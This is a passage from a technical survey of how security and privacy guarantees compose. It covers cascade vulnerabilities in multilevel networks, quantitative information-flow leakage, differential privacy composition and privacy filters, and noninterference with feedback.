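Every system has a high enough rating for the data it holds. To check the network, Bistarelli and colleagues turn it into a weighted graph. Each point is a level on a particular system, so T(E) stands for top-secret data on E, and S and C stand for secret and confidential. An arrow's weight is the effort needed to move data along it:

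- A link between systems has weight 0.
- A move to a higher level within a system also has weight 0, because the rules allow it.
- A move to a lower level within a system has the weight of that system's rating, with B1, B2 and B3 counted as 1, 2 and 3.

The weight of a path is its *largest* weight, and the attacker chooses the easiest path:

effort(*u*, *v*) = the minimum, over all paths from *u* to *v*, of the largest weight on the path.

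The network is free of cascades if, for all levels *l* and *l′* and all systems *s* and *s′* that hold them,

risk(*l*, *l′*) ≤ effort(*l*(*s*), *l′*(*s′*)).

Here risk(*l*, *l′*) is the least effort that moving data from *l* to *l′* may take under the rules. It is 1 from secret to confidential, 2 from top secret to secret, 3 from top secret to confidential, and 0 for any move upwards.

Suppose E holds top-secret data and G has a confidential user. The data G holds requires a rating of at least B1, so G's weight *g* is 1 or 2.

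| Path | Weights | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| T(E) → T(F) → S(F) → S(G) → C(G) | 0, 3, 0, *g* | 3 |
| T(E) → S(E) → S(H) → S(G) → C(G) | 2, 0, 0, *g* | 2 |

The attacker takes the second path, so the effort is 2. The accepted risk of 3 exceeds this effort, so the condition 3 ≤ 2 fails. Top-secret data can reach a confidential user through systems rated B2 or lower, although the rules require B3 for that flow.

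If the links run both ways, the top-secret data on F is exposed too. An attacker can send it over the top-secret link to E and then along the same path without breaking F, because F's B3 rating protects data only while it stays on F.

Raising either E or G to B3 would fix the network, but raising H would not, because H only passes secret data along. Cutting the link between E and H would also work, but it would block legitimate transfers of secret data from E to G.

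### Finding cascades

Millen (1991), in *The Cascading Problem*, finds the easiest path between every pair of points with a standard shortest-path algorithm. Number the points, and let *P**ₖ*(*i*, *j*) be the effort from point *i* to point *j* when paths may stop only at the first *k* points on the way. Then

*P**ₖ*(*i*, *j*) = min { *P**ₖ₋₁*(*i*, *j*), max( *P**ₖ₋₁*(*i*, *k*), *P**ₖ₋₁*(*k*, *j*) ) }.

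At each step, the algorithm checks whether a detour through point *k* would be easier than the best path found so far. In the example, the effort from T(E) to C(G) is 3 when the path can stop at T(F), S(F) and S(G), and it falls to 2 when the path can also stop at S(E) and S(H). The final step compares every effort with the accepted risk.

Cascade vulnerabilities can be detected in polynomial time. The algorithm in *The cascade vulnerability problem* (Horton, Harland and colleagues, 1993) takes *O*(*an*³) time and *O*(*an*²) space for *n* computers and *a* levels. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* reduces the time to *O*(*CD*² + *LD*) when every level ranks above or below every other, where *C* is the number of computers, *D* the number of data levels and *L* the number of links. For 1,000 computers, 5,000 links and four levels, the first formula gives 4 billion and the second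 36,000, ignoring constant factors. With *U* classes of user and levels in any arrangement, the bound is *O*(*CD*²*U*² + *LDU*).

A simpler test, which the *Trusted Network Interpretation* calls the **nesting condition**, ignores the links. It requires that, for every two systems, either their ranges have no level in common or one range contains the other. Millen and Schwartz (1988) prove in *The cascading problem for interconnected networks* that this condition is sufficient to prevent cascades.

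In a network with three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), any path from top secret down to confidential must include a system that lowers data from top secret and a system that lowers data to confidential. If ranges have no gaps, a single system that does both covers all three levels. If two different systems do this, both ranges include secret, so they overlap. The nesting condition then requires one range to contain the other, so the larger range covers all three levels. In either case, the system that covers all three levels must have a B3 rating, and the attacker has to break it.

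In the example, E and G both hold secret data but neither system's range contains the other's, so the network fails the test. The network would fail even if E and G had no connection at all, so a failure means only that a more exact test is needed.

The condition can also pass an unsafe network if data has categories as well as levels. Millen's example has three systems:

- The first holds top-secret and secret data in category A.
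- The third holds secret data in categories A and B together, and secret and confidential data in B alone.
- The second holds all of these.

The first and third ranges have no label in common, and the second contains both, so the condition holds. But an attacker can break the first system to relabel top-secret A data as secret, then send it to the second. The second system is allowed to add category B, because that makes the label more restrictive. The attacker then sends the data to the third system and breaks it to relabel the data as confidential B. The attacker never has to break the second system, which has the strongest protection. Millen describes a stricter nesting condition, due to Leonard Monk, that excludes this case.

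### Removing them

Repairing a network is much harder than checking it. Horton and colleagues show that removing every cascade within a given budget is NP-complete, even under restrictive conditions, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Gritzalis and Spinellis (1997), in *The Cascade Vulnerability problem*, explain that a fast method would also solve the known hard problem of choosing the fewest points in a planar graph so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. The resemblance is clear when a cascade passes through two systems, because upgrading either one removes it.

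If all the cascading paths are known, finding the cheapest set of upgrades that puts at least one sufficient upgrade on every path is an integer programming problem. Solving such problems exactly is also NP-hard in general, though good approximate methods exist. Gritzalis and Spinellis proposed a randomised search for the vulnerable paths but had not yet evaluated it on real problems.

Most detection algorithms report only one path between two points, even if there are several. Bistarelli and colleagues list them all with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Their variables record where data enters and leaves each system along a path. The conditions allow only real links and flows and require the risk to exceed the effort, so every solution is a cascading path. They discard any path that contains a shorter cascading path, because cutting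 any link on the shorter one breaks both.

Choosing which links to cut is the next step. In one of their examples, five links L1 to L5 form four cascading paths:

L1–L2,  L2–L3,  L3–L4,  L4–L5.

Their method repeatedly cuts the link that appears on the most remaining paths, choosing at random if there is a tie. Afterwards it restores any link that did not need to be cut. Suppose it cuts L3 first and then L2, which leaves only the path L4–L5.

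| Third cut | Links it can restore | Final cuts |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | L3 | L2 and L4 |
| L5 | none | L2, L3 and L5 |

Both results are safe, and restoring any one of the removed links in either would bring back a cascade. But the second cuts three links when two would be enough. Bistarelli and colleagues claim that their method removes a minimal number of links in polynomial time, but the number is minimal only in the sense that no cut is redundant. Finding the *smallest* set is still NP-complete, and listing all the paths, which has to be done first, is NP-hard. The constraint method still gives an administrator more information about the network and a reasonable repair.

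### A safe network is not a safe component

Large networks would be easier to check if an administrator could approve a small network once and then treat it as a single system. Millen shows that this is unsafe. His example can use systems with the same ranges as E, F and G. Connecting E and F at the secret level forms a network, X. X has no cascade, because only F holds confidential data and F is rated B3. An administrator might therefore treat X as one B3 system that covers all three levels.

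When G is connected to F at the secret level, the new network appears safe if X counts as a single B3 system. But an attacker can break E to relabel top-secret data as secret, pass it through F without breaking F, and break G to relabel it as confidential. This takes an effort of 2, not 3. Freedom from cascades is therefore not composable, even when the outside connection goes through the strongest system in X.

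According to Millen, a network can be treated as one system if every part that holds data at more than one level is strong enough for the whole network's range of levels. To meet this condition, E would need a B3 rating, although its own data requires only B2.

Encryption can hide a cascade in a similar way. Suppose two systems communicate through highly rated encryption devices. The devices deliver secret data to the other end as intended, so an attacker only needs to break the two systems. This is hard to see on a diagram of the physical wires, where the attacker seems to have to break one of the encryption devices. Millen therefore adds a direct link to the graph wherever two devices share an encrypted connection.

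### Is breaking two systems harder than breaking one?

All these calculations use the largest weight on a path, so breaking E and then G counts as no harder than breaking E alone. Bistarelli and colleagues define assurance levels in a way that supports this: anyone who can break a system at one level can break any system at that level or below. The largest weight is the right choice if the levels measure an attacker's skill, but if they measure time or money, the second break adds to the total. Even then, the ratings are only ranks, so adding a 1 and a 2 does not show that the two breaks together are as hard as breaking a B3 system.

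According to Abrams and colleagues, T. M. P. Lee used probabilities in 1989 to argue that two B2 systems in series resist attack about as well as one B3 system, or better, if their flaws are independent. Gritzalis and Spinellis explain that the chance of breaking both is roughly the square of the chance of breaking one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a certain attacker has a 10% chance of breaking a B2 system and a 1% chance of breaking a B3 system. The result for two B2 systems depends on how often the second falls once the first has fallen:

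| Relation between the two B2 systems | Chance that the second falls if the first does | Chance that both fall |
|---|---|---|
| Independent flaws | 10% | 1% |
| Some flaws in common | 50% | 5% |
| The same flaws | 100% | 10% |

Only the first pair is as strong as the B3 system. Lee's comparison also assumes two B2 systems, but a network that spans top secret to confidential may rely on one B2 system and one B1 system.

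Lee warns that independence is hard to show in practice. Two systems may run the same operating system, or separate implementations of one flawed design. Millen adds that an attacker doesn't need physical access to both, because untrusted software spreads easily, as viruses do. The *Trusted Network Interpretation* lets administrators ignore a cascade if coordinated attacks are unlikely, for example because the systems have no software or users in common. Administrators who standardise on one B2 product can't make that argument, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one copy can use it in all the others.

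## Adding up partial leaks: entropy bounds and differential privacy

Leakage measured in bits looks easier to add up than assurance levels, and for suitable measures the bounds do add if the components make their random choices independently. For example, if one such component leaks at most 0.1 bits of a secret and another at most 0.2, the pair leaks at most 0.3. If the components share random choices, the pair can reveal the whole secret even when each component alone reveals nothing.

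### Leakage as a better guess

Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, describe a system as a channel, a table *C* that gives the probability *C*[*x*, *y*] of each output *y* for each secret *x*. The adversary knows this table, knows the probability π[*x*] of each secret beforehand, and gets one guess. Before seeing any output, the adversary does best to name the likeliest secret, and is right with probability

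*V*(π) = max*ₓ* π[*x*].

After seeing the output, the adversary names the likeliest secret given that output, and is right with probability

*V*(π, *C*) = Σ max*ₓ* π[*x*] *C*[*x*, *y*], summed over all outputs *y*.

The **min-entropy leakage** is log₂ of the ratio of the second probability to the first, so a leak of one bit doubles the chance of a correct guess.

If both values of a secret bit are equally likely, a sensor that reports it correctly 90% of the time raises the adversary's chance of guessing it from 0.5 to 0.9, a leak of log₂ 1.8 or about 0.85 bits. If the bit is instead 1 with probability 0.9, a single report of 0 only makes the two values equally likely. The adversary may as well guess 1 whatever the sensor reports, so the leakage is zero. École Polytechnique's *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014), a set of lecture slides, warns that zero leakage of this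 kind does not make the output independent of the secret. Two reports of 0 are enough to outweigh the adversary's initial belief that the bit is 1. Two independent readings therefore raise the chance of a correct guess from 0.9 to 0.972, as Kawamoto and colleagues calculate, which is a leak of 0.11 bits even though each reading alone leaks zero.

Leakage for one fixed π is therefore the wrong quantity to add. The **min-capacity** is the largest leakage over all choices of π. It occurs when all secrets are equally likely, and equals

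log₂ Σ max*ₓ* *C*[*x*, *y*], again summed over all *y*.

It is zero only if the output really is independent of the secret. (The capacity of McCullough's composite, calculated earlier, is a different measure that averages over many uses.)

### Channels in series and in parallel

Espinoza and Smith (2012), in *Min-entropy leakage of channels in cascade*, proved that when one channel's output is the next channel's input, the min-capacity of the combined channel is at most the smaller of the two channels' min-capacities. Anyone who holds the first channel's output could run the second channel on it, so the second channel cannot add information. The combined min-capacity also cannot exceed the second channel's, because each entry in the combined table is a weighted average of the entries in one column of the second channel's table. An average never exceeds the largest entry, so the sum of the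 column maxima is no larger than in the second channel's table.

For a fixed π, only the first half holds, because two channels in series can leak more than the second does alone. Suppose a secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first channel sends 0 if the secret is 0; if the secret is 1, it sends 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The second flips whatever it receives with probability 0.2. Its input is 0 in 80% of cases, and its output never makes 1 the better guess, so it leaks nothing about its own input. But the same output raises the chance of guessing the original secret from 0.5 to 0.62. The min-capacity of the two in series is still lower than that of either channel, at 0.31 bits compared with 0.49 for the first and 0.68 for the second.

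In parallel, both channels read the same secret and the adversary sees both outputs. The channels are *independent* if, for every secret *x*,

*C*[*x*, (*y*₁, *y*₂)] = *C*₁[*x*, *y*₁] · *C*₂[*x*, *y*₂].

The largest value of a product is at most the product of the largest values. Summing over all pairs of outputs and taking logarithms gives

min-capacity of the pair ≤ min-capacity of *C*₁ + min-capacity of *C*₂.

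Kawamoto and colleagues credit this bound to Espinoza and Smith's *Min-entropy as a resource* (2013). If the channels read separate secrets, the two sides are equal.

Such bounds matter because the combined table quickly becomes too large to compute. Kawamoto and colleagues study Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by forwarding it through randomly chosen users. On a network of moving phones, the route keeps breaking and the protocol has to run again, which gives an observer another chance to learn who the sender is. The table grows exponentially with the number of runs, but the bound can be computed from the leakage of each run alone.

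The bound can be very loose. In one of their examples, ten copies of a channel read one of three secrets. The capacities add up to 4.1 bits, although 1.6 bits would identify the secret completely and the true leakage is 0.13 bits. Leaving out one secret that has a probability of only 1%, and adding a small allowance for the error, lowers the bound to 0.74 bits.

### Two harmless outputs that share a random bit

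The bound for parallel channels can fail if the channels are not independent. Let *s* be a secret bit and *r* a fair random bit independent of *s*. One channel prints *r* and the other prints *s* ⊕ *r*. Neither output alone reveals anything about *s*, but XORing the two gives *s*.

| Secret *s* | Random bit *r* | First channel prints | Second channel prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
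| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each channel prints 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the secret is, so each has a min-capacity of zero. But the two outputs agree exactly when *s* = 0, so together they reveal the secret. With *n* random bits and an *n*-bit secret, the same construction leaks all *n* bits, even though each channel alone still has a min-capacity of zero.

Kawamoto and colleagues use this example to show that independence is essential, and their proof for Shannon's **mutual information** shows where the extra bit comes from. Mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), is the average reduction in uncertainty about *X* from seeing *Y*. For a secret *X* and outputs *Y*₁ and *Y*₂,

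*I*(*X*; *Y*₁*Y*₂) = *I*(*X*; *Y*₁) + *I*(*X*; *Y*₂) + *I*(*Y*₁; *Y*₂ | *X*) − *I*(*Y*₁; *Y*₂).

The third term measures how much the outputs reveal about each other once the secret is known. It is zero when the channels are independent, and the total leak is then at most the sum of the individual leaks. In this example it is one bit, because anyone who knows *s* can work out either output from the other.

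An evaluator who examines the second channel alone finds a perfect one-time pad. The leakage figure on its certificate is correct, but it does not show that another component publishes the pad. To rely on the sum of the components' leakage figures, an integrator also needs evidence that they draw their random bits independently, and testing either component's outputs alone cannot provide that evidence.

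### Anonymised tables that intersect

Protections for published personal data can fail in the same way even when they use no randomness. A table is ***k*-anonymous** if every record shares its non-sensitive values, such as an age range and part of a postcode, with at least *k* − 1 others. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes two hospitals that each publish such a table. Alice's employer knows her postcode, that she is 28, and that she recently visited both hospitals.

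| Hospital | Records that could be Alice's | Conditions listed in them |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (twice) |
| Second | 6 | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (twice), cancer (twice) |

Only AIDS appears in both rows, so the employer learns her diagnosis. This happens even though both hospitals kept their promises, one to hide her among at least four people and the other among at least six.

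Ganta and colleagues measured how often this **intersection attack** works. From each of two census databases, they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately, and treated occupation as the secret. With *k* = 5, the attack found the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the first database and 60% in the second. It narrowed the occupation to four or fewer possibilities for more than 60% of the shared people in the first and about 95% in the second. The researchers assumed that the adversary can tell which group a person belongs to. For one anonymisation method, a simple rule identified the correct group about 70% of the time.

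Raising *k* reduced the damage, and so did two stricter definitions: ℓ-diversity, which requires variety within each group, and *t*-closeness, which requires each group to resemble the whole table. Neither stopped the attack, because two varied lists may still have only one entry in common. Both definitions also made the tables much less useful. In the second database, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 under ℓ-diversity and almost 1,300 under *t*-closeness. Ganta and colleagues point out that the designers of these schemes never intended them for people who appear in several independent releases. A hospital cannot easily avoid this, since it doesn't know what other organisations will publish.

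### Differential privacy

**Differential privacy** limits how much any one person's data can affect what a program publishes. Two datasets are *neighbouring* if they differ in one person's record. A randomised program *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets *D* and *D′* and every set *S* of outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Differential privacy is called *pure* when δ = 0 and *approximate* otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing Alice's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

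*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who sees how many staff are receiving treatment for cancer. If the count goes from 7 to 8 on the day Alice joins, the employer can guess that she is one of the patients. To make each count ε-differentially private, the publisher adds a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. When ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 in one count and 20 in the difference between two counts, which hides a change of 1 well.

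**Basic composition** says what happens when several such programs run on the same data: the values of ε add up. Let *M*₁, …, *M**ₖ* be pure, with parameters ε₁, …, ε*ₖ*, and let each use its own random choices. Because the choices are independent, the probability of a list of outputs *y*₁, …, *y**ₖ* is the product of the separate probabilities. Hence

Pr[*y*₁, …, *y*ₖ from *D*] / Pr[*y*₁, …, *y*ₖ from *D′*] = the product of the *k* separate ratios ≤ exp(ε₁) · … · exp(εₖ) = exp(ε₁ + … + εₖ).

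Adding up the probabilities of all the lists in a set *S* gives the definition of (ε₁ + … + ε*ₖ*)-differential privacy. For approximate differential privacy, the values of δ add up too.

The theorem is false without fresh randomness, which the proof uses in its first step. Suppose the publisher adds the *same* random number to both of the employer's counts. Each noisy count is still private on its own, but subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and gives exactly 1. The pair *r* and *s* ⊕ *r* reveals *s* in the same way, with exclusive or in place of subtraction.

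The other reason the definition composes is that it holds whatever the adversary already knows. Suppose an adversary knows every record except Alice's and considers two possible versions of her record equally likely. By Bayes' rule, an ε-private release multiplies the odds between them by at most exp(ε), so with ε = 0.1 the adversary's confidence can rise from 50% to at most 52.5%. The argument works for any starting odds, whether they come from gossip, a hospital's *k*-anonymous table, or an earlier private release. A second ε-private release therefore multiplies the updated odds by at most another exp(ε).

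Ganta and colleagues, who credit the idea to Dwork and McSherry, prove that approximate privacy also resists arbitrary side information. They note that another relaxation, which drops exp(ε) and limits only the difference between the two probabilities, fails completely. For instance, a program could pick one of *n* people at random and publish their whole record. Changing one record would shift every probability by at most 1/*n*, but the program would still expose somebody every time, so δ has to be far smaller than 1/*n*.

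The guarantee covers only what Alice's own data adds. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, people who know that she smokes will draw conclusions about her whether or not she took part. The guarantee also weakens with each release. Organisations don't have to coordinate for the theorem to apply, but someone would have to add up all their values of ε to know how much protection she has left.

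### Why many small leaks add up slowly

Steinke shows that basic composition is the best possible result for pure privacy. If one person's record raises each of *k* counts by 1, some outputs reach the full ratio exp(*k*ε). These outputs are rare because the Laplace noise has to be positive in every count, which has probability 2⁻*ᵏ*, or about one in a million for 20 counts. We can ignore them if we accept a small extra failure probability δ′.

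The **privacy loss** of an output is the natural logarithm of its probability under *D* divided by its probability under *D′*. It measures how strongly the output supports *D* over *D′*. For example, *randomised response* reports a secret bit correctly with probability exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)), or 52.5% when ε = 0.1. A correct report adds 0.1 to the privacy loss and an incorrect one subtracts 0.1. Over 1,000 reports, most of these changes cancel out, leaving an average loss of about 5 with a standard deviation of about 3. Basic composition allows for a loss of 100, which would require all 1,000 reports to be correct.

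**Advanced composition**, proved by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan in 2010, makes use of this cancellation. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, state it as follows: *k* releases, each (ε, δ)-private, are together (ε*′*, *k*δ + δ′)-private for

ε*′* = ε √(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(exp(ε) − 1).

The first term grows with the square root of *k*. The table compares the total ε for pure releases with ε = 0.1 each. The last two columns allow a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

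| Releases | Basic | Advanced | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 | 19.3 |

The advanced bound is worse than the basic one for ten releases but much better for a hundred. Even the optimal total for a hundred releases, 4.8, lets the odds change by a factor of about 120. Designers therefore usually fix the total first and calculate the ε for each release from it. A total of 1 over 1,000 releases allows ε = 0.001 for each by basic composition and about 0.0058 by advanced composition. The larger ε reduces the noise in each count to about a sixth of what basic composition requires.

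The optimal column rests on a discovery by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath. For any two neighbouring datasets, we can reproduce the output of any ε-private program exactly by running randomised response and then processing the reported bit without looking at the data again. Processing cannot reveal more than the bit did, so *k* independent randomised responses are the worst case. When the programs have different values ε₁, …, ε*ₖ*, the best total is the smallest ε*′* for which

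Σ max{exp(*a*) − exp(ε*′*) exp(*b*), 0} / [(1 + exp(ε₁)) · … · (1 + exp(ε*ₖ*))] ≤ δ′.

The sum runs over every way of splitting the releases into those with correct reports and those with false ones. For each split, *a* is the total ε of the first group and *b* is the total ε of the second.

If all the ε's are equal, only the size of each group matters, and the sum has *k* + 1 different cases. If they differ, it has 2ᵏ terms, or about a billion for 30 releases. Murtagh and Vadhan prove that computing the optimum exactly is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, even when every release is pure and the total ε is small. The practical consequences are mild, because Murtagh and Vadhan also give a polynomial-time method that approximates the optimum as closely as the user wants. They built it into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget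 among the statistics they publish.

### Accounts kept in other units

Designers often measure each release in units that are easier to add, then convert the total to (ε, δ) at the end. Under **Rényi differential privacy**, a release with privacy loss *Z* has parameter ρ at a chosen α > 1 if the mean of exp((α − 1)*Z*) is at most exp((α − 1)ρ). When releases are combined, their ρ's add up as long as α is the same for all of them.

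Under **Gaussian differential privacy**, a release is μ-Gaussian private if using it to tell *D* from *D′* is at least as hard as using one draw to tell a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with variance 1. The squares of the μ values add up across releases, so 100 releases with μ = 0.1 have a total μ of √(100 × 0.01) = 1. This measure suits long sequences of releases because the sum of many small privacy losses tends towards a normal distribution.

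Describing each program's privacy loss with a single number can also waste much of the privacy budget. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a program that ignores its input with probability 1 − *p* and always adds normal noise with standard deviation σ. If *p* is tiny, the program hardly ever uses the data, but its Gaussian parameter is 1/σ for every *p* above zero. To avoid this, an accountant can keep the whole probability distribution of each program's privacy loss and combine the distributions numerically. A compromise is to record several (ε, δ) pairs for each program. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) derives the exact total for that case.

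### Budgets chosen along the way

The theorems so far assume that each release's privacy parameters are fixed in advance. In practice, an analyst may look at one answer before choosing the parameters for the next. A **privacy filter** tracks the parameters used so far and refuses any release that would exceed the privacy budget. The simplest filter, described in *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026), adds up the ε's and δ's. It gives the full guarantee, and so do filters that use Rényi or Gaussian units. The advanced composition formula does not give this guarantee, because it can fail when the analyst chooses the parameters along the way.

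Exact accounting can fail too. The following example uses unrealistically large numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. The budget is ε = ln 2 and δ = 2/9, so Pr[*D*] − 2 Pr[*D′*] must be at most 2/9 for every set of outputs. The analyst first receives a bit that identifies the dataset correctly with probability 2/3. The second release can be either another such bit or a "lottery", which reveals the dataset outright with probability 2/9 and otherwise outputs nothing.

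| Second release | Pr of the most revealing outputs under *D* | The same under *D′* | Pr[*D*] − 2 Pr[*D′*] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always another bit | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Always the lottery | 2/9 | 0 | 2/9 |
| Another bit if the first pointed to *D*, otherwise the lottery | 14/27 | 1/9 | 8/27 |

Both fixed plans just fit the budget, so a filter that checks each path's exact privacy loss will allow either release. But an analyst who chooses between the releases after seeing the first answer exceeds the budget, because a second bit is most useful when it confirms the first, and the lottery is most useful when the first bit was misleading.

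Regehr and colleagues prove that such a filter works for every budget only if all the permitted releases, and all combinations of them, can be ranked in a single order from less to more revealing, which is true of almost no realistic set of releases. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) reports the same failure for the subsampled Gaussian program, the main tool of private machine learning. Still, over *k* rounds, the true parameters exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of *k*, at least for releases that are equally revealing in both directions.

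Regehr and colleagues also give a safe alternative. Their filter tracks the remaining budget, and after each release it sets a new remainder that, combined with the privacy loss from that release, still fits within the old one. With a Gaussian budget and many small pure releases, it allows on average π/2 times as many releases as the earlier Gaussian filter, the same number as if the analyst had fixed them all in advance.

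A filter might allow even more releases by looking at the answers themselves. If most answers happen to reveal nothing, it could continue until one does. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) proves that this can allow arbitrarily more releases than a filter that knows only which programs ran. However, the point at which the filter stops also reveals information. The paper shows that no deterministic filter based only on the accumulated privacy loss and the rules for current and future releases can protect every process and still be minimally useful. Randomizing the filter's decisions can remove some of these limits.

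### Several conversations at once

Many private systems answer a series of questions and remember secret random choices between them, so the definition of privacy has to cover analysts who choose questions based on earlier answers. Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan (2024), in *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms*, describe a system that first prints a random whole number between 1 and 1/δ, then publishes the entire dataset if the next question is that number. An analyst who wrote the questions beforehand gets the dataset with probability δ, while one who reads the number first can get it every time. Interactive differential privacy therefore requires the (ε, δ) limit to hold for every strategy the analyst might follow, just as nondeducibility on strategies required secrecy to hold for every strategy.

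If an analyst queries several such systems at once, an answer from one can shape the next question to another. The first system's own privacy guarantee does not obviously cover questions informed by the second system's answers about the same people. Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, proved that for pure privacy this **concurrent composition** causes no extra privacy loss. They extended the reduction to randomised response so that it covers interactive systems. For any two neighbouring datasets, a program that receives a single noisy bit can replace the real system for the whole conversation. The same program works for every analyst, much as one simulator works for every environment in universal composability. An analyst who queries *k* systems in any order therefore learns no more than someone who holds *k* independent noisy bits, and the ordinary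 composition theorems apply to those bits.

Cryptographic protocols often compose less well. Vadhan and Wang point out that standard zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why, can stop being zero-knowledge when one prover takes part in several at once.

For approximate privacy, Vadhan and Wang proved only a weaker bound, with a total δ up to exp(ε′) times as large. Lyu removed this extra factor in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022). Haney and colleagues showed in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) that any filter that is valid for single releases is also valid for concurrent conversations.

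Henzinger and colleagues extend these results to data that changes while the systems are running, even if the adversary influences the changes. The one exception they found concerns systems that hold data about different people. The ε and δ of such systems normally do not add up, because each person's data reaches only one system. This still holds for changing data if δ = 0 (pure privacy), but not if δ > 0 and the number of systems is unlimited.

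To see how it can fail, suppose each system has a one-in-a-million chance of announcing at the start that it will publish everything it receives. Each system is private with δ = 10⁻⁶. If an adversary can start a million of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one will make the announcement, and the adversary can then direct Alice's data to it. If every system had to receive its data before it started, the adversary would have to choose one before seeing any announcement. Henzinger and colleagues prove a tight bound for changing data that depends on the product of the values 1 − δᵢ, which in this example is the probability that no system makes the announcement.

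## Controlling the connections instead of the parts

Leakage budgets, like the stricter definitions of secrecy, place requirements on the components. An integrator whose components satisfy only GNI can instead leave them unchanged and restrict how they are connected.

### Removing the loop, or slowing it down

Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved two theorems in *The composability of non-interference*. The first confirms McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition if there is no feedback. In a network without loops, we can number the components so that every message goes to a component with a higher number. After a secret input changes, we correct the components in that order. Each component's inputs are final by the time we reach it, so we correct it at most once.

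As Mantel describes it, the second theorem allows feedback if the designer adds a delay component to every feedback loop that involves high events. This component holds each message it receives until after the next low event. By Mantel's zipping lemma, a return link that carries only low messages needs no delay, because corrections never change low messages.

We can test this on McCullough's systems A and B, which answer each other's high messages and may report an empty queue if nothing is pending when "cancel" passes between them. Put a delay component, D, on the link from B back to A. Without any high message, the low user can see both reports. The same must be possible after a high message:

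| Event | Pending in A | Pending in B | Held in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| High message arrives from outside | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cancel" reaches A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A answers, sending a message to B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B answers, sending a message to D | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Cancel" passes from A to B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both print "nothing to cancel" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D releases the message to A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

D cannot release the message before "cancel" passes, because no low event happens in between. B still makes its correction too early, as in the original example, but the correction now reaches A only after the low event. Corrections can therefore go round the loop at most once between low events.

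A later result by Zakinthinos and Lee on two-component feedback implies that any third component in the loop is enough to preserve GNI, however long it holds messages. The stricter rule still has an advantage because it can remove the strong statistical leak left by the simple relay described earlier. If A and B always answer before the next low event, and D is in the loop, the message is always in D when "cancel" passes, so the chance of seeing both reports is the same whether or not the Trojan horse sends a message. If A or B is slower, the leak returns.

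The delay also makes high users depend on low ones. If the low users do nothing, D never releases anything, and high traffic around the loop stops. An untrusted user can therefore interrupt the service, though this reveals no secrets.

### The cut principle

A designer may not need every component to satisfy GNI if all the routes out of the secret part of a network pass through a few channels. *A Cut Principle for Information Flow* (Guttman and Rowe, 2015) models a network as a graph of locations joined by one-way channels. Each location has its own set of traces. An execution is a set of message events in which the events at each location, taken in order, form one of that location's traces.

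For a set of channels *C*, a *C*-run is everything that happens on those channels in some execution. There is **no disclosure** from source channels *S* to observed channels *O* if every *S*-run can occur in the same execution as every *O*-run. Guttman and Rowe summarize this condition as "Everything possible is compossible," a slogan borrowed from Leibniz.

A set of channels *K* is a *cut* if every path between *S* and *O* crosses it. The theorem is that no disclosure from *S* to *K* implies no disclosure from *S* to *O*. To see why, choose any *S*-run *s* and any *O*-run *o*:

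1. Some execution contains *o*. Let *k* be what happens on the cut in that execution.
2. Since *S* discloses nothing to *K*, another execution contains both *s* and *k*.
3. Take the source side of the second execution and the observer's side of the first. They agree on the cut, and every location lies wholly on one side, so together they form an execution that contains both *s* and *o*.

Most useful networks have to disclose something. One of Guttman and Rowe's examples is a firewall with two routers, one next to the internet and one next to the internal networks. In a simplified version with only outbound traffic, the inner router forwards web requests and discards private packets. An internal network may send it one private packet *p*, one web request *w*, both in either order, or nothing. The cut is the link between the two routers.

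| What crosses the link | What the internal network may have sent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing, *p*, *w*, *pw* or *wp* |
| *w* | *w*, *pw* or *wp* |

In the first row, the link shows nothing, but the network may still have sent *w*, because the router may not have forwarded it yet. From the second row, an observer can tell that there was a web request but not whether there was a private packet. To describe such limits, Guttman and Rowe use a **blur operator**, which expands a set of source runs to include every run that the observer must be unable to distinguish from one already in the set. Here it groups "nothing" with *p*, and *w* with *pw* and *wp*. Each row contains all or none of each group, so the link respects the limit.

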